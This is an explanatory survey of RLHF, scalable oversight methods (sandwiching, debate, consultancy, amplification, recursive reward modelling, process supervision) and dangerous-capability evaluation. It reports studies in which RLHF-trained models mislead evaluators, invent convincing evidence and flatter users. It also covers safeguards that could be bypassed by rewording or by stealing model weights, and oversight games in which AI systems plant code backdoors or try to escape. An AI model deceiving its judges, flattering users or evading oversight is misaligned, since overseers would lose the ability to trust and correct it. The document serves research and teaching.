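# Scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluation after reinforcement learning from human feedback

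## What human feedback can check, and where it fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and further training steers the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for language models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one. The method depends on that ability, so when the person comparing two answers cannot tell which is right, training rewards the one that looks right.

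Two practices grew out of this limit. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that a judge cannot reliably assess unaided. The judge is the person or model whose verdict is used as a training signal or a measurement. Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a weapon, even if the model behaves politely in ordinary use. It does not change the training signal.

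### From comparisons to a trained model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) popularised the term "scalable oversight" for cases where a designer knows how to evaluate a system's behaviour but cannot do so often. Its example was an office cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking the staff whether they had lost anything would settle each case, but the robot cannot ask about every object. One remedy the paper suggested was to train a model on the few evaluations available and use its predictions in place of the rest.

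*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made that idea work on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, usually within three to five seconds. Because the system trained on a reward learned from these comparisons, people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the game or simulator. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can easily recognise even though it is hard to specify in code.

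Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They began with about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Nine ranked responses contain 36 pairs, so one sitting produced a lot of comparisons. The reward model learned from these pairs. It is itself a language model, altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response, and its loss on each pair is:

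loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives 2.5 to the response the judge preferred and 1.5 to the other. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers the preferred response. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge had picked the other response, the difference would be −1, the predicted probability 27%, and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs.

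Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and Christiano and colleagues compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

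In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Unchecked, this drifts towards strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

Averaged over responses, this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, the penalty also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

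Training on human feedback worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. But the contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and they were judging answers to everyday requests, most of which were well within their competence.

### How a judge's mistakes become the target

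The reward model's loss depends on which answers judges prefer, not on which are true. If 73 of 100 judges prefer a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question over a correct, hedged one, the loss is lowest when the wrong answer scores about one point higher. Collecting more labels from the same judges makes the estimate of that gap more precise but does not correct the error.

Optimisation then enlarges the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known result that, in the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the right one otherwise. If about three-quarters of the judges prefer the wrong answer, giving it a one-point reward advantage, training raises its share to 65% with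 β at 0.5 and to 97% with β at 0.2.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained to predict human judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' votes. For the programs, they simulated a hurried human by giving full reward for passing the two easiest tests. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

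| Setting | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgement is worse than random guessing. After RLHF, the story model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote.

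These numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the story questions never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the story's opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question, so it could learn only to sound right. When they reran the general-reward setting with full stories, a newer base model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Even when they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

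Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, since real judges do not have time to read long documents either. That is true of some judges, but the original paper did not mention this choice, and a developer who noticed such cuts would normally fix them. The table is best read as an extreme case, in which the training signal carries almost no information about correctness, and it is a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

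Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added a false hint from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others.

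So the same training makes a model more truthful on most such questions and less truthful on a large minority, depending on what the reward favours. The 30–40% figure describes the reward models, not the behaviour of any product, because the researchers told the model which side to take when generating the scored responses. Products have shown the problem too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

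Developers may not notice bad labels from the usual check on a reward model, which is how often it predicts the human choice on pairs it has not seen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped a share of the labels at random and retrained. With 10% flipped, that accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap in reward between better and worse answers, which drives the later training, halved once 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller of two reward models and 33% in the larger. Wu also had 50 annotators choose between two responses, then secretly showed them the rejected one as their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some went on to praise the answer they had just rejected, so asking judges to explain their choices may not help much either. This suggests that many of these preferences were weakly held, but 91% is not an error rate for RLHF labels, because no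 real pipeline swaps answers like this.

### Three reasons a task exceeds its judge

Some of these failures come from bias, which careful instructions or better-chosen raters might reduce. Others occur because the task is beyond the judge, which can happen for different reasons that need different remedies.

A judge may lack the knowledge. Someone who never studied chemistry cannot tell a workable synthesis route from a plausible fake, and an extra hour with the answer will not change that. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had this case foremost in mind when they defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. (They also ran an early trial of sandwiching, which tests an oversight method on non-experts using tasks that experts can check.)

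A judge may know enough to evaluate an answer but have too little time. For Wen's story questions, groups of three to five readers with no time limit produced the correct answers, so careful reading was enough, but three minutes was too short for it. Developers can pay for longer judgements, but the same budget then buys fewer of them. Amodei and colleagues illustrated this problem with a cleaning robot in 2016 and called it scalable oversight.

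An output may also be too large or too tangled for anyone to inspect as a whole. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes this problem from the effort of frequent checking and gives book summaries and complex code as examples. Even with a free week, an expert cannot hold a million lines of code in mind. The judge needs the work broken into pieces, but must also consider faults in how the pieces fit together. Wen's student programmers faced a smaller version of this problem. The RLHF-trained programs had fewer separate functions and more convoluted logic, and the students resorted to running tests instead of reading the code.

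Most hard cases combine all three difficulties. If an AI agent rewrites a bank's payment system overnight, the reviewer may not know the old programming language and may have until Friday to check more changes than anyone could read by then. Research has covered these difficulties unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no literature on scaling human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated AI research. It also reports finding no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, ten years after the term came into use.

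### A stronger judge, or a test of what the model could do

When a human judge can't reliably evaluate a model's work, one response is to strengthen the judge. Researchers have tried dividing the work into checkable parts, giving the judge AI critics, having two AI systems debate in front of the judge, and training strong models to improve on a weak judge's labels. The other response is to accept that training may have failed somewhere and assess how much damage the model could do if it has.

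A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone works hard to bring the ability out. Its *disposition* is what it tends to do when people use it. *Safeguards* are the measures around it, such as filters on its answers, monitoring, limits on who has access, and security for the files that contain it. Suppose a model knows enough virology to help someone build a pathogen. Training may have given it a disposition to refuse, and a filter may act as a safeguard by blocking the answer. The model still has the capability in either case, and someone could use it by finding wording that gets around the refusal, or by stealing a copy of the model and training the refusal away.

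RLHF and scalable oversight mainly shape a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave. Better verdicts should produce better-behaved models, but even an excellent judge sees only the behaviour that turns up in training, and its verdicts don't show how much harm a lapse could cause. A capability test addresses that directly. If a model can't do a dangerous task even after a serious effort to make it succeed, safety on that task doesn't depend on the model's disposition. Once the model can do the task, safety depends on disposition and safeguards, and the test improves neither. Capability tests also don't address harms that require no rare ability. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a patient's wrong dosage is dangerous because it flatters, a problem that better feedback can fix.

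The distinction between ability and disposition also matters when running the tests. In the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes, co-founder and head of research at the evaluation organisation METR, told Filan that a model may decline a test task that looks nefarious. Such a refusal is evidence about the model's disposition, so it would be a mistake to record it as a lack of ability.

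Before moving to capability testing, Barnes worked on oversight research at OpenAI, running experiments in which people debated in front of a judge. Paul Christiano took a similar path. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on concrete problems, the 2017 paper on learning from preferences and the InstructGPT paper, and had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. Barnes led the centre's evaluation team, which tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR.

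Barnes told Filan that METR wants to evaluate whatever matters most to the case that an AI system is safe. For the models of 2024, that was their limited capability. Barnes expected that for later models it might be evidence about their alignment or about whether people could keep them under control, and so did not present capability testing as a permanent substitute for the earlier work.

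## How to tell whether an oversight method works

Testing a scalable oversight method requires checking the answers it produces, but researchers develop these methods for answers that nobody can check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a basic obstacle, since people by definition struggle to evaluate performance on such tasks. Researchers usually work around this by choosing questions that somebody can answer, withholding those answers from the judge, and hoping that the results carry over to harder questions.

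The answer key does not have to be complete. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers tasks too broad for any single expert, where a specialist may only be able to say that a particular answer is wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a model answers wrongly, it will have picked the ruled-out option a third of the time on average, so tripling the share of questions on which it picks that option gives an estimate of its error rate. Tripling also magnifies chance variation, so the estimate needs more questions than an exam with a complete answer key to be equally precise.

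### Sandwiching

The best-known test design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues first tried out. It needs a task that the model knows more about than non-experts do but less about than experts do. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result.

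Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. Clinicians would grade the results, and the researchers would revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade the results once a model outperforms them all.

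Bowman's team simplified this by letting participants chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of specialist exam questions. Another five answered 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

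| Condition | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same people, voting with weight for confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone by a wide margin. But the researchers excluded one participant from each group because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help and so did not count as non-experts. The exclusions were reasonable, though they made it harder to observe cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman model could do. They were overconfident as well. When their combined vote on an exam question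 reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), raises a more serious doubt. It found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because harder questions prompted longer conversations. But participants could also have produced this pattern without scrutinizing the model at all, by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the others.

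A rough calculation shows how much participants could gain by copying the model whenever they didn't know an answer. If they guessed among four options on the exam questions they didn't know, they must have known about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they instead copied the model on the rest, and it was right 57.2% of the time there too, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman's team measured. The same calculation gives 72% for the questions about stories, against a measured 76.8%, so the conversations with the model may have contributed more there. Gains from this strategy shrink as models come to know everything their judges know.

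### Accuracy, and what to compare it with

The simplest way to measure an oversight method is to compare how often a judge reaches the right answer with it and without it. But it is easy to improve on an unaided judge. For example, if a question is about a story the judge cannot read, almost any system that quotes from the story will help.

High accuracy may not require oversight. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right just as often.

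An oversight method should do better than simply accepting the model's answers, and that can be hard. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

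Most experiments on debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers, use a different comparison, called consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the system. A judge who always agrees will score 50%, so judges can no longer do well by trusting the system blindly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

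But consultancy is a weak baseline. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate outperformed consultancy, but cautioned that consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. Sudhir and colleagues objected more bluntly that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

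An alternative is open consultancy, in which the AI chooses the answer it will defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it because it does not force the consultant to argue for an answer it would reject. But the results depend on how often current models choose the right answer, which may be a poor guide to how a future model with reasons to deceive would choose. A careful experiment would include both versions.

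A judge who gives the same verdict every time can also score well on plain accuracy. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are correct, approving all of them scores 80%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 combines precision (the share of those verdicts that were right) with recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that received it). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Approving all 100 answers gives an F1 of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is 0.44.

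### Performance gap recovered

Some experiments replace the human judge with a small AI model and train a stronger model on its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success in such experiments by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between a weak baseline and a ceiling that the strong model closes. The baseline is the small model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The result is the strong model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, mistakes included. With a baseline of 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a result of 81%, PGR is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the small model, and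 a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show how large the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is. In one pairing in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supervisor scored 57.9% on MMLU and the ceiling was 60.9%, so a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change PGR by about 33 percentage points. On another task, the same supervisor scored 89.4%, above the supposed ceiling of 89.1%, which makes PGR meaningless.

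The ceiling is also not a true upper limit, because a weak supervisor may know things that the strong model does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The supervisors scored 79.2%, the strong models trained on their labels scored 82.5%, and the usual ceiling was 86.3%. Those averages give a PGR of 0.46. Counting every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right raises the ceiling to 89.2% and lowers PGR to 0.33.

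The choice of test data can also make a method look better or worse than it is. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to maximise PGR, and the agents found that the most common answer to each problem on a maths test was often correct. A method can exploit that pattern without learning anything from a weak supervisor. Unfamiliar test data can have the opposite effect. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the best method fell 5.45 points short of the ceiling on new kinds of data, but weak labels accounted for only 0.23 of those points. The rest came from the change of data, which also hurt models trained on correct labels.

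### Agent score difference

Accuracy describes the judge's verdicts, but a developer who plans to train on those verdicts also needs to know what behaviour they reward. Sudhir and colleagues proposed to measure this directly. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with an AI agent arguing for the true answer and once with the agent arguing for the false one. The agent's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to whichever answer it defended. The agent score difference is the honest agent's expected score minus the dishonest agent's:

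agent score difference = log p(honest agent believed) − log p(dishonest agent believed)

If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

Two judges can be equally accurate but give a model very different incentives. Suppose a model tells the truth 80% of the time and a trusting judge always believes it. The judge is right 80% of the time, but the score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, so the model is rewarded as much for lying as for honesty. A more sceptical judge, who believes the model 80% of the time when it is honest and 20% of the time when it lies, is also right 80% of the time. The difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, and training on this judge's verdicts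 would push the model towards honesty.

Sudhir's team used a variant of the score that avoids infinite logarithms in a small demonstration on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge scored 1.24 with no help and between 0.28 and 0.37 under consultancy. Questioning a consultant apparently made this judge easier to manipulate, so a method could beat consultancy comfortably and still reward honesty less than leaving the judge alone. One weakness of the measure is that the dishonest agents lie because they are prompted to, so it assumes that current models can imitate a deceptive one reasonably well.

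### Estimating success as the gap grows

A test with one judge and one model leaves open what happens when the next model is much stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approached this with Elo ratings. They had language models play four games, each between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. From the win rates of every pairing they gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the chess formula:

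P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. In their account, skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. The slopes differed a lot between games. Stronger models were much better at planting faults in code but hardly any better at finding them. In the main debate test, greater general ability helped judges but made almost no difference to debaters.

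Engels' team used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success have a 49% chance overall. For each game, the team chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance, and calculated that chance for a final model 400 general Elo points above the first overseer.

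| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a hidden enemy through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately planted fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks much better than it is because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimates also assume that linear trends continue beyond the models tested, and they treat popularity on Chatbot Arena as a measure of intelligence. They are more useful for showing that success falls as the gap widens than as forecasts for any real system.

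### Artificial gaps and shared errors

All these tests need a judge who is at a disadvantage, and the easiest way to create one is to hide information. In many debate experiments, the AI systems can read a story that the judge cannot. A quotation can give this judge the missing evidence, but it may not help a judge who lacks expertise. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from better judgement. In their own tests, on programming and logic puzzles, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, still list as a research direction tasks where the judge has as much evidence as the debaters.

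With a small model as the judge, nothing has to be hidden, but small models make different mistakes from people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have detailed knowledge of human behaviour, which could make a human judge's errors easy to imitate. Today's strong models have no comparable knowledge of small models' errors, so they may learn the task more easily without copying those errors. Their training text also contains many examples of human-level work on these tasks, while there may be no such examples for superhuman tasks. Both differences could make experiments look more encouraging than they should.

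A judge and a model can also share the same errors, and the judge then approves the mistakes that most need catching. Measuring this takes care because accurate models often agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If two models with this accuracy agree on 94%, the excess is 12 points out of a possible 18, or 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined this calculation to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for the probabilities models assign to each option.

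Researchers had nine judge models mark free-form answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%. Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem for long. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. These findings are correlations. A causal test would need a way to make a model less like the others without also making it less capable, and nobody has a good one yet.

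## Splitting the work of judging: amplification, recursive reward modelling and AI critics

A person who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge parts of it. Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page report recommending one of two designs for a city's transit system. The report cites 400 sources, contains pages of cost calculations and relies on code that forecasts passenger numbers. A city official with a week to review it could check some of the citations and little else. With one AI assistant to look up sources, another to redo the calculations and a third to test the code, the official might reach a sound verdict on the whole report.

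Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, turn this idea into training procedures in which each generation of AI helps people supervise the next.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed having a person answer hard questions with help from several copies of the AI system being trained. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines their answers. The AI then learns to predict the combined answer from the original question alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for a human with access to the model M, and defines the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

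At first the AI's answers are useless, so the person can only answer questions that need no help, such as what a similar tram line cost per kilometre. The AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then estimate the construction cost of a whole design by asking the AI several such questions, and the AI learns to produce that estimate directly. Later the person can ask for each design's total cost, usefulness and risks, and combine the answers into a recommendation. If every question splits into five at each of four levels, the AI eventually learns to answer directly a question that would otherwise need 625 answers at the lowest level.

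People decide which smaller questions to ask and how to weigh the answers, for example how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth, but nobody grades the finished recommendation. To save people's time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to imitate these decisions and used it to generate most of the training data.

The experiments used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program instead of a person splitting up the questions. In one task, the AI had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 63 times. For 20 shuffles, the program asked where the item would be after 10, then where an item starting in that position would be after 10 more. The AI learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of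 examples, whereas amplification called the question-splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task.

Each task had a known and perfect way to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, started from the assumption that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. In recursive reward modelling, people first use ordinary human feedback to train an AI assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a second AI on a harder task, and so on. For the transit report, the levels might look like this:

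| Level | What the AI does | Who judges it | What help the judge has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks a source, a calculation or a piece of code | A person with the source, figures or code to hand | None |
| 2 | Writes the transit report | The city official | The level 1 assistants |
| 3 | Drafts a 30-year plan for the city | The official | The level 2 AI, which can report on the plan's transit proposals |

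Every level is a round of RLHF on the judge's verdicts. Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation. Imitation trains the AI to give the answer that the team would have put together. With a learned reward, the AI can find other ways to score highly, so it might write a better report than the official and the assistants could have written together, but it can also exploit whatever they fail to check. For example, if no assistant looks for missing evidence, training won't reward the AI for including studies that count against its recommendation.

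Leike and colleagues therefore want the judge's work to be divided so that nothing is left out. They suggest that one AI could propose a division while another looks for omissions.

They support their starting assumption with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Without an assistant, the AI searches for an output x that passes the judge's test, φ(x). With an assistant, the problem becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is an output x that the judge accepts whatever response y the assistant gives". Each further level adds another alternation of ∃ and ∀.

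The assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, since "yes" takes no effort to write and may take months to check. Leike and colleagues expect it to hold again if the judge also asks for an explanation. That is plausible for a cost estimate but less so for a forecast, because a good explanation can support a wrong answer.

### A tree of book summaries

OpenAI tested this approach on a realistic task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to train a model to summarise novels without asking people to read them. A simple program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The same model then summarised batches of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at the first stage, and repeated the process until one summary remained. Each stage shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

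People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different stages of this tree. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given at that stage, which might itself consist of summaries. Without the tree, somebody would have had to read a whole book for each judgement, which the researchers estimated would have cost over 50 times as much.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that the human summaries sometimes received too. But on average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

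Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than summaries from any single stage, because mistakes from every stage ended up in the final text. The feedback could not easily correct these mistakes. If a summary of chapter five named the wrong murderer, a higher-level summary that repeated the name would match its input and could still earn a good rating.

Other mistakes came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The model had only this passage and summarised the request as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes such as a slowly growing resentment, where each sign is too small to include in a chapter summary. The transit report could have the same problem if every chapter made a slightly generous assumption about passenger numbers,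 because an assistant checking one chapter would find nothing worth mentioning.

More feedback higher up the tree did not solve these problems. A model trained only on the first branch of each tree did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was increasingly working from inputs unlike those it had trained on. The model could process only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so it needed the tree as much as the judges did. Newer models can process an entire novel at once, but human judges still have the same limits on how much they can read.

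### Rewarding the steps or the answer

A chain of reasoning is already divided into steps, so nobody has to decide how to split it. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. If an AI estimates the cost of a tram line, a supervisor judging the outcome might have to wait years for the actual bill, but one judging the process can start with the first line of the calculation.

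Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school maths. The rates of wrong final answers were similar, at 16.6% for a model trained on final answers and 14.8% for one trained to imitate written solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step-by-step feedback. These reasoning-error rates are averages over raters who often disagreed. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters marked an error, the rates fall to 2.1% and 0.5%, and if one rater is enough, they rise to 22.8% and 7.1%.

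A much larger experiment favoured process supervision on final answers too. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style maths problems. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and for most of the data stopped at the first mistake. A reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution was the probability that every step was correct:

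score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. When the reward model was trained on step labels, the chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the reward model trained on step labels chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

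Those two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained reward model to supply the labels. Process supervision still gave better results. But the team used the reward models only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The people labelling steps could also see the correct final answer, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings but would not be available to someone judging new research.

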